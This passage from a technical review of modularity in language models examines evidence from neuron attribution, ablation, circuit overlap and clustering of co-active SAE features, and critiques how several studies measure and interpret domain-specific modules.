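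The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in a neuron's activation. Suppose that raising the activation from 1 to 2 changes the answer a lot, but raising it from 2 to 3 changes nothing. At 3 the gradient is 0 and so is the score, even though replacing the 3 with a 1 would change the answer. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, reduce this problem by computing gradients at several points between the two inputs. They add that even these estimates are more reliable for ranking components than for measuring the size of each effect.

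Han and colleagues used the simpler version, computed the scores at the last token of the prompt, and added them up over all the pairs in a task. They kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive scores, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. These lists leave out attention heads, neurons that work against the right answer, and anything that neurons do at earlier tokens. For example, if neurons at the position of "keys" detect that the subject is plural and attention carries this information to the last token, only the neurons that use it there can be included.

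### How much the lists overlap

Han and colleagues computed the Jaccard overlap (shared neurons divided by all the neurons on either list) for every pair of tasks in each model and averaged the results into one 46 × 46 matrix. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Shuffling the domain labels 10,000 times gave p < 0.0001. The difference was significant in all six models, with averages of 11.1 to 14.2% within domains and 2.3 to 3.5% across them.

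Jaccard percentages are easy to misread. If both lists have n neurons and k are on both, then

J = k / (2n − k), so k/n = 2J / (1 + J)

An overlap of 12.9% therefore means that two tasks share about 23% of their neurons, or about 460 of the 2,000 on each list. An overlap of 3.0% means that they share about 6%, or about 120. Two random lists would share only about two neurons, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.05%, because each neuron on the first list has a 0.1% chance of being on the second. The domains are thus far from independent, with about 60 times as much overlap as chance would produce. Tasks within a domain also differ considerably, since typically more than three quarters of the neurons on each task's list are missing from the other's.

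Random lists are a weak baseline because the neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the middle and late layers. But even if every list came from the same tenth of the neurons, chance would produce an overlap of only about 0.5%.

Overlaps between pairs of tasks don't show that a domain has a common core of neurons that all its tasks use. Suppose three tasks use 1,000 neurons each, and each pair of tasks shares 230. All three tasks could share the same 230 neurons, or each pair could share a different 230, with no neuron used by all three. The Jaccard matrix would be the same in both cases.

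Formal reasoning also weighs heavily in the average, because its 20 tasks make up 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. Many of these tasks are close variants, such as adding two numbers in digits and in words. Counting each domain equally lowers the average within domains from 12.9% to 11.4%, so the difference from 3.0% doesn't depend on this imbalance.

To see whether the four domains emerge without labels, the researchers linked each task to the five tasks with the most similar neurons and applied hierarchical clustering, stopping at four clusters. The adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the domains was 0.78. Putting three of the formal tasks in the physical cluster, with everything else correct, would give 0.81, and putting four there would give 0.75. The match is good, but the researchers set the number of clusters, so the result doesn't show that four is the natural number.

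The choice of 0.1% matters more. The table shows how the overlaps change when the lists include more or fewer neurons. The last column is calculated for random lists of the same length.

| Neurons on each list | Within domains | Across domains | Ratio | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
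| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

The difference remains significant throughout, but its size falls sharply as the lists get longer. With the top 5%, a task shares about 25% of its neurons with a task in the same domain and 19% with a task in another. Han and colleagues point out that longer lists must overlap more by chance, but this explains only a little of the change. Subtracting the random overlap from both figures in the last row raises the ratio from 1.4 to about 1.5. If only half of all neurons have positive scores, the random overlap is about twice as high and the ratio rises to 1.8. The main reason is probably, as the researchers say, that the most important neurons are specialized and the less important ones are shared. If so, the models have small sets of specialized neurons among many shared ones, with no sharp boundary between the two.

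### Running one task without another task's neurons

The scores are only estimates, so Han and colleagues tested the lists by ablation. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task (the source). While the model performed a different task (the target), they set each of these neurons to its value on the target's alternative input. If addition and multiplication depend on the same neurons, disrupting the neurons for addition should also make the model worse at multiplication.

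Across all 2,070 combinations of source and target tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not. The drop was therefore about 10 times as large within a domain, while the overlap in neurons was only about 4 times as large. Either the neurons that same-domain tasks share are especially influential, or the loss of accuracy grows faster than the number of neurons affected.

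The next table gives the results by domain. The third column shows how ablating a domain's neurons affects the other domains, and the fourth shows how ablating the other domains' neurons affects that domain.

| Domain | Drop within the domain | Drop in other domains | Drop caused by other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
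| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal tasks again dominate the average, and this time their weight affects the result more. If each domain counted equally, the average drop within domains would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

Social reasoning is the weakest case. The difference between the 7.9-point drop within the domain and the smaller drops in the other two columns was not statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146). Yet the neurons used by its tasks overlapped significantly more with each other than with those of other domains (8.6% against 3.0%). A block in the overlap matrix therefore does not establish that a domain has its own module, even when the matrix is built from estimates of causal importance.

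The results also depend on whether the researchers replace an ablated neuron's activation with its value on an alternative input that requires a different answer (counterfactual ablation), its average over a set of texts (mean ablation) or 0 (zero ablation).

Setting a neuron to zero can give it a value it rarely has, so the model may fail because its internal state is abnormal, regardless of what the neuron normally does. Average values are usually closer to normal but can cause the same problem, because a combination of averages may not occur on any real input. Counterfactual values come from a real input, which is why Hanna and colleagues and Han and colleagues prefer them.

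However, counterfactual values can also push the model toward the wrong answer, in addition to removing information. Suppose that a model's preference for the right answer is 10, that a set of neurons contributes 6 of this, and that the same neurons would contribute −6 on the alternative input and 0 on average. Mean ablation leaves a preference of 4, so the model still answers correctly and the neurons look dispensable. Counterfactual ablation leaves 4 − 6 = −2, so the model answers incorrectly and the same neurons look essential.

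Han and colleagues compared the three methods in Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the drop within the domain when its neurons are ablated, followed by the drop in other domains from the same ablation.

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
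| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The drop is larger within the domain in every cell, so the neurons are selective under each ablation method. But mean ablation of the physical neurons lowers accuracy on other physical tasks by only 1.8 points. The model can evidently do nearly as well without the information in these neurons, even though giving them the wrong information causes errors. This is much better evidence that the neurons are specialized than that physical reasoning requires them. The lists of neurons are also short, and ablating more neurons lowers accuracy further but less selectively. With counterfactual ablation of the top 5% in the same model, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them, weighting the four domains equally.

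The researchers also asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With the language neurons set to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. With the physical neurons set to zero, its grammar was fine but its conclusions were wrong. This illustrates the difference between the two sets, but it comes from a single question and uses the top 5% of neurons, a cutoff at which the domains share many more neurons.

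### Whether the blocks only reflect topic

The blocks could still come from the tasks' topics rather than their kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues give two arguments against this explanation.

The first uses GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters. It answered both versions correctly in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3 to 9% of the pairs in the other domains. Those low scores are below the chance rate of 25% because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer in both versions. Its overlap was 2.67 times as high within domains as across them, but without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.57 and was barely significant (p = 0.05). GPT-2 separated language from the rest but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning. It received the same prompts, so their wording alone can't produce the full pattern.

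This argument is limited because a large model also represents topics in much more detail than GPT-2 does, so its neurons might separate the domains by topic where GPT-2's can't. The measurement is also coarser for GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. The top 0.1% is only about 37 neurons, so a single shared neuron changes the Jaccard overlap by more than a percentage point.

For the second argument, the researchers compared the neuron matrix with four baseline matrices that measure how similar the prompts are. The first uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in each prompt and gives more weight to rare ones. The second averages fixed word vectors from GloVe. The third uses SBERT, a model trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. The fourth averages the input embeddings of Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers clustered each baseline matrix in the same way as the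 neuron matrix. They also used regression to estimate how much more two tasks' neurons overlap when the tasks are in the same domain, holding the similarity of their prompts constant.

| Matrix | Adjusted Rand index | Effect of domain on overlap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 | – |
| SBERT | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GloVe | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| TF-IDF | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-32B input embeddings | 0.04 | 0.42 |

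The neurons recover the domains much better than any of the baselines do, and the effect of domain remains significant in every regression. But that effect is much smaller with SBERT, the only baseline that takes each word's context into account, than with the other three. A richer measure of meaning might reduce it further.

Han and colleagues did not test the obvious candidate, a matrix of the model's own hidden states in the middle layers. Input embeddings are a poor substitute because they ignore context and their average gives common words a lot of weight. The researchers also don't report centring them, so a shared direction may hide differences between the tasks. The index of 0.04, far below GloVe's 0.36, probably reflects these choices more than how well Qwen2.5-32B represents meaning.

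It is therefore unclear whether the neuron lists group the tasks any better than the hidden states do. One could test this by averaging each task's hidden states at the last token, centring the averages, and repeating the clustering and the regression at every layer. If the middle layers also gave an index near 0.8, the four blocks in the neuron matrix would add little evidence for modules, and the ablations would be the main evidence. If the hidden states grouped the tasks by format or vocabulary while the neuron lists still grouped them by domain, the lists would contain information that ordinary similarity matrices miss. A stricter test would use the difference between the hidden states for the original and alternative inputs, because attribution patching also starts from a difference.

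The ablations don't fully answer the objection about topic. Removing neurons that represent heaviness would affect many physical tasks and few social ones, even if those neurons did no reasoning. Tasks that combine the topic of one category with the reasoning of another would be more informative. The study already includes two that come close, both logic tasks that use words for people and their traits. One is about what follows from "All chefs are doctors", and the other is about farmers who are proud, smart or bold. If their neurons overlap more with those for code and arithmetic than with those for social tasks, topic is unlikely to explain which tasks share neurons.

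### Grammar and other uses of language

Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar division in five smaller models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and found much less of it in the overlaps between tasks. They compared five formal tasks, which test grammar, word forms and word categories, with five functional tasks, which involve recalling facts, tracking a situation or reasoning. "Formal" refers to the form of language, so a task that requires comparing two years counts as functional.

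Instead of listing a fixed number of neurons, they looked for each task's circuit. They ranked the connections between attention heads, MLP blocks, and the model's input and output, then kept as few of the top-ranked ones as possible while preserving at least 85% of the model's performance. All other connections carried values from the alternative input. The share of performance that a circuit preserves is its faithfulness:

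F = (m_circuit − m_alternative) / (m_full − m_alternative)

where m_full is the model's preference for the right answer when it runs normally, m_alternative is the preference when it runs entirely on the alternative input, and m_circuit is the preference when only the circuit carries the original values. If these are 0.8, −0.6 and 0.59, F is 1.19/1.4, or 0.85.

This also lets researchers compare two tasks by running one with only the other's circuit. Jaccard overlap counts every shared connection equally, whereas this measure, cross-task faithfulness, gives more weight to the connections that matter. The table gives the medians.

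| | Two formal tasks | Two functional tasks | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Cross-task faithfulness | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Formal tasks overlap barely more with each other than with functional ones, and hierarchical clustering by overlap mixes the two groups. For example, three formal tasks form a cluster that then merges with a functional task, the comparison of years. Clustering by cross-task faithfulness groups all five formal tasks together, apart from the rest. The separation is only relative, since a circuit from one formal task typically recovers just 11% of the performance on another. In the journal version, Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, though not every task needs all of them.

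Some of the overlap comes from connections that every task uses. All the circuits included every MLP block. Leaving out the connections common to all the circuits shrank them by at least half, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. The use of sentences in the functional tasks doesn't explain the overlap either. In Llama-3 8B, the researchers added two tasks without sentences, plain sums such as "25 + 3 =" and repeating a random token, and their circuits still had an average overlap of 0.09 with those of the formal tasks.

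Differences in circuit size complicate these figures. The circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of the connections on average, and the one for remembering the colours of objects contained 3.00%. Two circuits of those sizes can't have an overlap above 0.24, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Han and colleagues avoid this by selecting the same number of neurons for every task in a model. But their lists then include unimportant neurons for tasks that depend on very few, and leave out important ones for tasks that depend on many.

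The wider selection may also explain part of the disagreement between the studies. The ratio of 0.15 to 0.11 is about 1.4, the same as Han and colleagues found with the top 5% of neurons. This is at most a hint, because connections and neurons are different units. Hanna and colleagues also repeated their analysis for what they call neurons and found little overlap between any tasks. But their neurons are coordinates of the vectors that attention heads and MLP blocks output, while Han and colleagues counted units inside the MLP, so the two sets of overlaps aren't directly comparable.

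The overlap among language tasks probably also depends on which tasks were chosen. Five of the eight language tasks in the larger study test agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject or "these" to a plural noun, and three of those are variants of one task. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found that different types of agreement task use the same units, so we should expect high overlap among these five. Other parts of grammar may not share units. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found a shared mechanism for sentences in which a word such as "what" stands in for a missing phrase later on, but no unified mechanism for words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negation. The language block may therefore largely reflect agreement. Recomputing the overlap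 with only one agreement task and the tasks on word forms, word categories and negation would show how much remains.

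## Finding modules by clustering neurons and features that are active together

Comparing the neurons that tasks rely on can only reveal modules for the tasks included in the study. If a model had a module for legal wording or for keeping track of quotation marks, Han and colleagues would probably miss it with their 46 tasks. Alternatively, researchers can run the model on a large and varied collection of text, record which neurons or SAE features are active on which passages, compute an affinity (a similarity score) for every pair of these units, and cluster the units. This requires no task labels, but someone must then work out what each cluster responds to.

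Activity alone doesn't show whether a unit affects the output, so a cluster of units that are active together is only a candidate module until it is tested by ablation.

### Measuring whether two features are active together

Suppose that a researcher cuts the text into blocks and notes, for each SAE feature, whether it is active anywhere in each block. Every pair of features then has four counts:

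| | Feature j active | Feature j inactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature i active** | m₁₁ | m₁₀ |
| **Feature i inactive** | m₀₁ | m₀₀ |

The Jaccard overlap is m₁₁ / (m₁₁ + m₁₀ + m₀₁). It ignores the blocks in which both features are inactive, and it doesn't correct for chance. The phi coefficient does both:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √((m₁₁ + m₁₀)(m₀₁ + m₀₀)(m₁₁ + m₀₁)(m₁₀ + m₀₀))

This is the Pearson correlation between the two features across blocks, with each feature coded as 1 when active and 0 when inactive. It is 0 for independent features, 1 for features that are always active in the same blocks, and negative for features that are active together less often than expected by chance. The table compares the two measures over 1,000 blocks.

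| Blocks with each feature | Blocks with both | Expected by chance | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 900 and 900 | 810 | 810 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 10 and 500 | 10 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The features in the top row are active together five times as often as expected by chance. Those in the middle row are independent, yet their Jaccard overlap is more than twice as high because both are active almost everywhere. Clustering by Jaccard overlap would tend to group very common features together, whatever they respond to.

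Phi's weakness is that it favours pairs of features that are about equally common, as the bottom row shows. The rare feature is active only when the common one is, as a feature for integral signs might be with a general feature for mathematics, but phi can't exceed 0.10 for two features with these frequencies. The overlap coefficient, which divides m₁₁ by the smaller of the two features' counts, gives this pair the maximum score of 1, but it also gives the independent pair 0.90.

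### Spectral clustering

Once every pair has an affinity, the researcher needs a way to divide the units into groups. A common choice is spectral clustering, which works as follows for k groups:

1. Add up each unit's affinities with all the other units. The total is the unit's degree, d.
2. Divide the affinity between units i and j by √(dᵢdⱼ), so that units with high affinity to everything don't dominate.
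3. Find the k eigenvectors of the resulting matrix with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list with one number per unit that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the matrix, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the numbers change.
4. Use each unit's k numbers, one from each eigenvector, as its coordinates, and run k-means on them.

For example, two features for code and two for dialogue might have an affinity of 0.8 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs. Every degree is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1, so step 2 changes nothing. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is (1, 1, 1, 1), which doesn't distinguish the features. The next is (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying it by the matrix gives 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6 for the code features and −0.6 for the dialogue features, so its eigenvalue is 0.6. The coordinates are therefore (1, 1) for both code features and (1, −1) for both dialogue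 features, and k-means easily separates the two pairs.

The procedure approximates a search for the division that cuts the least affinity relative to each group's total degree. Separating code from dialogue cuts four affinities of 0.1, and each group has a total degree of 2, so the score is 0.4/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.4. Splitting off a single feature gives a higher score of 1/1 + 1/3 = 1.33. Without dividing by the degrees, the division that cuts the least affinity would often just remove one isolated unit.

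Two units with little direct affinity can end up in the same group if many other units connect them. This helps when a module contains units that are active at different times, but it can merge unrelated units through a chain of weak links. The algorithm also assumes that affinities are not negative, but both phi and the cosine can be negative, so the researcher has to decide how to treat negative values.

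### Expert-like groups in pretrained models

Researchers looked for such groups in ordinary language models before SAEs became common. They were inspired by mixture-of-experts models, which replace an MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and use only some of them for each token. In *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) asked whether standard pretrained models already contain something similar. They cite evidence that only about 3% of the neurons in T5-Base, an early model from Google, were active in a single pass, and that neurons with similar functions were usually active together.

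Qiu and colleagues clustered the neurons by their input weights instead of their recorded activity. Since a neuron's activation depends on how well the input matches these weights, neurons with similar weights tend to respond to similar inputs. When they reordered the neurons by cluster, blocks appeared in a plot of activations that had looked random.

Different tasks used different experts, though some experts were active in nearly all eight tasks. But tasks of the same kind did not reliably use the same experts. One expert was used heavily in QQP and MNLI but hardly at all in MRPC and RTE, even though QQP and MRPC both test whether two texts mean the same thing, and MNLI and RTE both test whether one text follows from another.

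Fine-tuning GPT2-XL with these groups as experts raised its average score on the eight tasks from 84.61 to 85.45. The improvement remained after the researchers merged the experts back into an ordinary MLP, so it came from how the grouping affected training. The result shows that the groups are useful, but it does not show that each has its own function.

### Code and mathematics features in Gemma-2-2b

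Li and colleagues applied spectral clustering to SAE features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The SAE has about 16,000 features, of which an average of 41 are active on each token. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and papers, and took up to four blocks of 256 tokens from each. They treated a feature as active in a block if its strength exceeded 1 at any token.

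The long blocks can connect features that are never active on the same token, such as one for the start of a function definition and one for a closing bracket, which could both appear in the same piece of code. However, long blocks also make each feature active in a much larger share of blocks. If activity were spread evenly, 41 active features per token would make each feature active in nearly half the blocks. The average share is probably lower, because real features come in bursts and vary widely in frequency. But two unrelated features that are each active in half the blocks have a Jaccard overlap of 0.33, the same as the related pair in the table above, so correcting for frequency is important here.

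With two clusters, the features split into roughly equal groups, one active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and another for scientific papers. To label the groups, the researchers ran 10,000 documents through the model, found which group had the largest share of its features active in each block of text, and counted how often each group ranked first for each document type.

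The code and mathematics group appeared with all five measures of co-occurrence tested. These included phi, Jaccard, the overlap coefficient and simple matching, which is the share of blocks where both features are active or both are inactive. Simple matching is a poor measure for rare features, since two features that are active in 10 of 1,000 blocks each and never together score 0.98. The group appeared even with this measure, which suggests that the split between code and prose is very strong.

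The meaning of the split is less clear. Han and colleagues' clusters, which are based on neurons that contribute to the answers, also put most arithmetic and code tasks together, so the two studies are consistent. But code and mathematical papers both contain many symbols, digits and short lines, and a model that only detected these would have features that are active in both. Li and colleagues call their groups "functional" because the features are active together, but they did not test whether the model uses them together.

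### Whether the same features point in similar directions

Each SAE feature also has a direction in hidden-state space, which the clustering by activity ignores. This let Li and colleagues test in two ways whether features that are active together also point in similar directions, much as neighbouring parts of the brain often have related functions.

In one test, they clustered the features a second time, using the cosines between their directions, and compared these clusters with the activity clusters. They scored the match with adjusted mutual information (AMI), which averages 0 for unrelated groupings and is 1 for identical ones. In the other test, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's activity cluster from its direction and measured its accuracy on the 20% of features left out of training. Phi gave the best match in both tests.

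The match was 954 standard deviations above chance in the first test and 74 in the second. The chance baseline used shuffled cluster labels for the AMI and random directions for the classifier. Unfortunately, the paper shows the AMI values only in a graph, and the number of standard deviations is a poor measure of how close the match is.

With thousands of features, shuffled labels almost never produce an AMI much different from 0. If two groupings each divide N features into k equal groups, the standard deviation of the AMI over shuffles is approximately

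(k − 1) / (√2 · N · ln k)

For 16,000 features and two equal groups, the standard deviation of the AMI under chance is about 0.00006, so an AMI of just 0.06 would be more than 900 standard deviations above chance. Two groupings with that AMI agree on only about 64% of the features, compared with 50% for unrelated groupings. The same agreement among 160 features would be about 8 standard deviations above chance. With ten equal groups and 16,000 features, 954 standard deviations would correspond to an AMI of about 0.16. These examples assume equal group sizes and are not estimates of the paper's values, but they show that a result of 954 standard deviations is compatible with a weak match.

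The test is strong evidence that activity and direction are related, but the relation could be weak. It may also result partly from how SAEs work. A feature becomes active when the hidden state has a large enough dot product with the feature's encoder weights, which often resemble its decoder direction. Two features with similar decoder directions therefore tend to be active on the same hidden states, regardless of how the rest of the model uses those states.

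That can't be the whole explanation, because the relation varies with depth. Li and colleagues measured each feature's phi with its nearest neighbours by direction and with random features. Phi was higher for the neighbours in both layer 0 and layer 12, but the difference was smaller in layer 0, where the same mechanism should operate. An SAE trained on a model with random weights would be a better baseline than random directions, because it would show how much of the match the SAE produces on its own.

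### Dividing neurons and texts at the same time

Li and colleagues formed their groups first and then worked out which documents activated them. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons and texts at the same time. It divides the neurons of all layers into K groups and the texts into K matching groups, so that each module consists of some neurons and the texts that activate them most.

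The researchers start with a table that has a row for each neuron and a column for each text. They fill each cell with the average absolute value of the neuron's activation over the text's tokens. They then standardise each row, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation above that neuron's average across the texts.

The method looks for the division F with the highest score

L(F) = ξ(F) × B(F)

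where ξ is the average value over all cells whose neuron and text belong to the same module. B measures balance. If module k contains |Uₖ| neurons and |Sₖ| texts, then

B(F) = K / Σₖ (1 / (|Uₖ||Sₖ|))

B is the harmonic mean of the modules' sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. For two modules of size 4, B is 4. Modules of sizes 1 and 9 have a higher ordinary average, 5, but their B is only 1.8, so the score penalizes very small modules.

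Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have the value 1 on two code texts and −1 on two poems, and neurons 3 and 4 have the opposite values. Putting neurons 1 and 2 in a module with the code and neurons 3 and 4 in a module with the poems gives ξ = 1 and B = 4, so the score is 4. If neuron 2 is moved to the poetry module, ξ falls to 0.5 and B to 3, so the score drops to 1.5.

There are too many possible divisions to check them all, so Yu and colleagues use an iterative algorithm, IterD. It starts with a rough division, for example from k-means. It then goes through the neurons one at a time and moves each to the module that gives the highest score, keeping the texts fixed. It does the same for the texts with the neurons fixed, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. As with k-means, this guarantees only that no single move would improve the result, and a different start could lead to a different division.

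The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using texts from a large instruction dataset for language models. The table compares three methods on the largest model, with ten modules. Spectral co-clustering is a version of spectral clustering that groups rows and columns at the same time.

| Method | Average activation within modules (ξ) | Balance (B, in millions) | Score (L, in millions) |
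|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.639 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.522 | 32.3 | 16.9 |
| IterD | 0.702 | 35.9 | 25.2 |

IterD has the highest score for every model and number of modules in the study, as expected, because it is the only one of the methods designed to maximize that score. Its lead over k-means comes mostly from balance, which is 74% higher, while activation within modules is only 10% higher. With 20 modules, IterD scores 9.0 and k-means 0.4, but their average activations are 1.008 and 0.903. K-means matched neurons to texts almost as well but scored lower because some of its modules were tiny. That is a fault only if real modules have similar sizes, and there is no obvious reason why a model should devote as many neurons to translation as to mathematics.

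Yu and colleagues also plot the average activation of each neuron group on each text group. They interpret the plot's bright diagonal as evidence that the modules are separate. The diagonal is too bright to come from noise alone. With ten groups of 700 texts and random activations, assigning every neuron to its best group would produce a diagonal average of only about 0.06. But the algorithm maximizes the diagonal's brightness, so that brightness can't show that the boundaries between modules are real.

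The plot can show two clear blocks even when there is no gap in the data. For example, neurons' preferences might range evenly from prose to code, with values on code texts spread uniformly between −1 and 1 and the opposite values on prose. Dividing these neurons in the middle would give an average of 0.5 within modules and −0.5 between them. A histogram of how much each neuron prefers its own module over the next best would help reveal whether there is a gap, because separate modules should leave few neurons near the boundary.

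The method also assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so the modules are "decoupled" by definition. Han and colleagues found that tasks in different domains shared many neurons once the lists included the top 5%, and exclusive modules can't represent this sharing. A neuron that contributes to both arithmetic and grammar goes to the module where it improves the score most. Even neurons that do the same thing on every text must be assigned to a module. Yu and colleagues describe the assignment as a neuron's primary function and suggest looking for its other functions afterwards, but the modules they report don't overlap.

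### What the modules predict

Yu and colleagues also ran a more independent test, with labels that the algorithm did not use. They trained a linear classifier to predict each text's category, such as mathematics, coding or translation, from the average activation of each of the K neuron groups. The table gives the accuracy on new texts for the 7-billion-parameter model with logistic regression. The middle column shows whichever of the five other methods did best.

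| Number of modules | Best other method | IterD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.5% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| 15 | 79.1% | 82.4% |
| 20 | 79.9% | 81.8% |

IterD leads at each size, as it did for the smaller models. But its lead here is much smaller than on the method's own score. With 20 modules, k-means reached 79.3%, only 2.5 percentage points less than IterD, even though its score was less than a twentieth of IterD's. The score therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much we can learn about a text from the modules.

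The comparison also lacks an important baseline, K random groups of neurons. Averages over random groups still differ slightly from text to text, and a classifier may be able to use those differences. If random groups reached 70%, most of the accuracy would come from having 20 numbers per text rather than from the choice of groups. Word counts might also predict the categories, so modules that reflect vocabulary could give high accuracy too.

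The researchers then used the module activations to build an inputs-by-inputs matrix of cosines between texts, which they averaged for each pair of categories. Texts in the same category had similar patterns, while most different categories had contrasting ones. The researchers single out linguistics and translation as related categories, with an average cosine of 0.168, which is modest but stands out against those contrasts.

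Yu and colleagues named each module by having a language model summarize the texts that activated it most. With ten modules, the 3-billion-parameter model had one for algorithmic programming and one for writing. With 20, it had several for programming, including code analysis and software systems, and separate ones for creative, formal and professional writing. They interpret this as a hierarchy of functions. But modules with similar names don't necessarily share neurons, so a stricter check would count how many of each smaller module's neurons came from the same larger one.

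They also suggest that some functions, such as information retrieval, need only the lower layers, while mathematics and code need deeper ones. That conclusion is based on where each module's neurons are, and the main experiments don't ablate any of them. The neurons most active on retrieval questions could be in the lower layers even if the answers also depended on neurons in later layers.

### Shared structure or shared topics

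All of these methods treat joint activity as a sign that units belong together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that raw co-activation does not distinguish features that jointly represent one concept from features whose concepts often appear in the same text, such as currency signs and digits on a price list. Features that are active on almost every input add to the problem because they are active together with every other feature.

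Clustering can also make the opposite error and separate features that represent one concept, because those features may rarely be active together. In Llama 3.1 8B, hidden states for days of the week form a circle, and those for temperatures form a line. Bhalla and colleagues call such curves and surfaces manifolds. An SAE can cover a manifold with a few features that are all active at every point, or with many features that are each active on a small part of it. In the second case, a feature for Wednesday and one for Thursday would rarely be active on the same token, so their phi over tokens could be negative. Their phi over blocks of 256 tokens might be positive, because a text such as a timetable mentions both days.

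Their remedy is the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model assigns each pattern of activity s the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how common feature i is. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly i and j depend on each other once the states of all the other features are known. It is 0 exactly when they are independent given the rest.

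A small example shows the difference from phi. Suppose that a general feature for code is active in 500 of 1,000 blocks. Features for semicolons and for indentation are each active in 80% of those blocks and 20% of the others, but are otherwise unrelated:

| Blocks | Number | With semicolons | With indentation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code feature active | 500 | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| Code feature inactive | 500 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
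| All | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 340 |

Semicolons and indentation have a phi of 0.36 across all the blocks. But within each upper row, they appear together exactly as often as expected by chance, so their coupling is 0. Each has a coupling of 0.69 with the code feature.

Bhalla and colleagues find groups by fitting the couplings and clustering the features by the couplings' absolute values, so features that tend not to be active together can still be in the same group. They first tried this on artificial data built from 48 known shapes, with four present at a time. The coupling matrix had clean blocks for the shapes when the SAE could use an intermediate number of features at once. The blocks were weak when it could use very few features and broke up when it could use many.

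They then compared five affinity measures on real SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B, using the three best features each for colours, days and temperatures. The Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, but so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that the other is. The cosine between the features' directions and the Pearson correlation between their activation strengths both failed to separate the groups. They didn't test phi, which is the Pearson correlation when each feature is recorded only as active or inactive.

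The failure of cosine similarity here and the result from Li and colleagues can both be true. Among 16,000 features, even a loose relation between activity and direction is easy to detect across broad groups such as code and prose, but it may be useless for deciding whether two particular features both represent temperature. This comparison also covers only nine features, so it can't establish which measure is best in general.

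The Ising model can only account for features that are included in it. If the SAE in the example had no general feature for code, the features for semicolons and indentation would have a coupling of 0.38, and their shared topic would look like a direct connection. The couplings also don't show why two features depend on each other directly. If "salt" and "pepper" appear together more often than any other feature can explain, their coupling will be positive even if the language model processes them separately. Applying the method to every feature is also hard, because an SAE with 32,768 features has about 540 million possible couplings.

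On real features, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found an unexpected group for measurement error and uncertainty in science. But Bhalla and colleagues describe recovering groups this way as "possible but unreliable", because many SAE features respond to a mixture of things. They consider it a workaround until researchers develop methods that look for whole groups from the start.

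An easier check is to compute phi separately within each type of document. In the example, this would reduce the phi between semicolons and indentation from 0.36 to 0 if the document types matched the code feature. The Pile labels every document with its source, so one could repeat Li and colleagues' clustering on only scientific papers or only code. Features that still formed a group there would have more in common than a preference for the same kind of document, which would make them better candidates for ablation.

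## Blocks of similar layers

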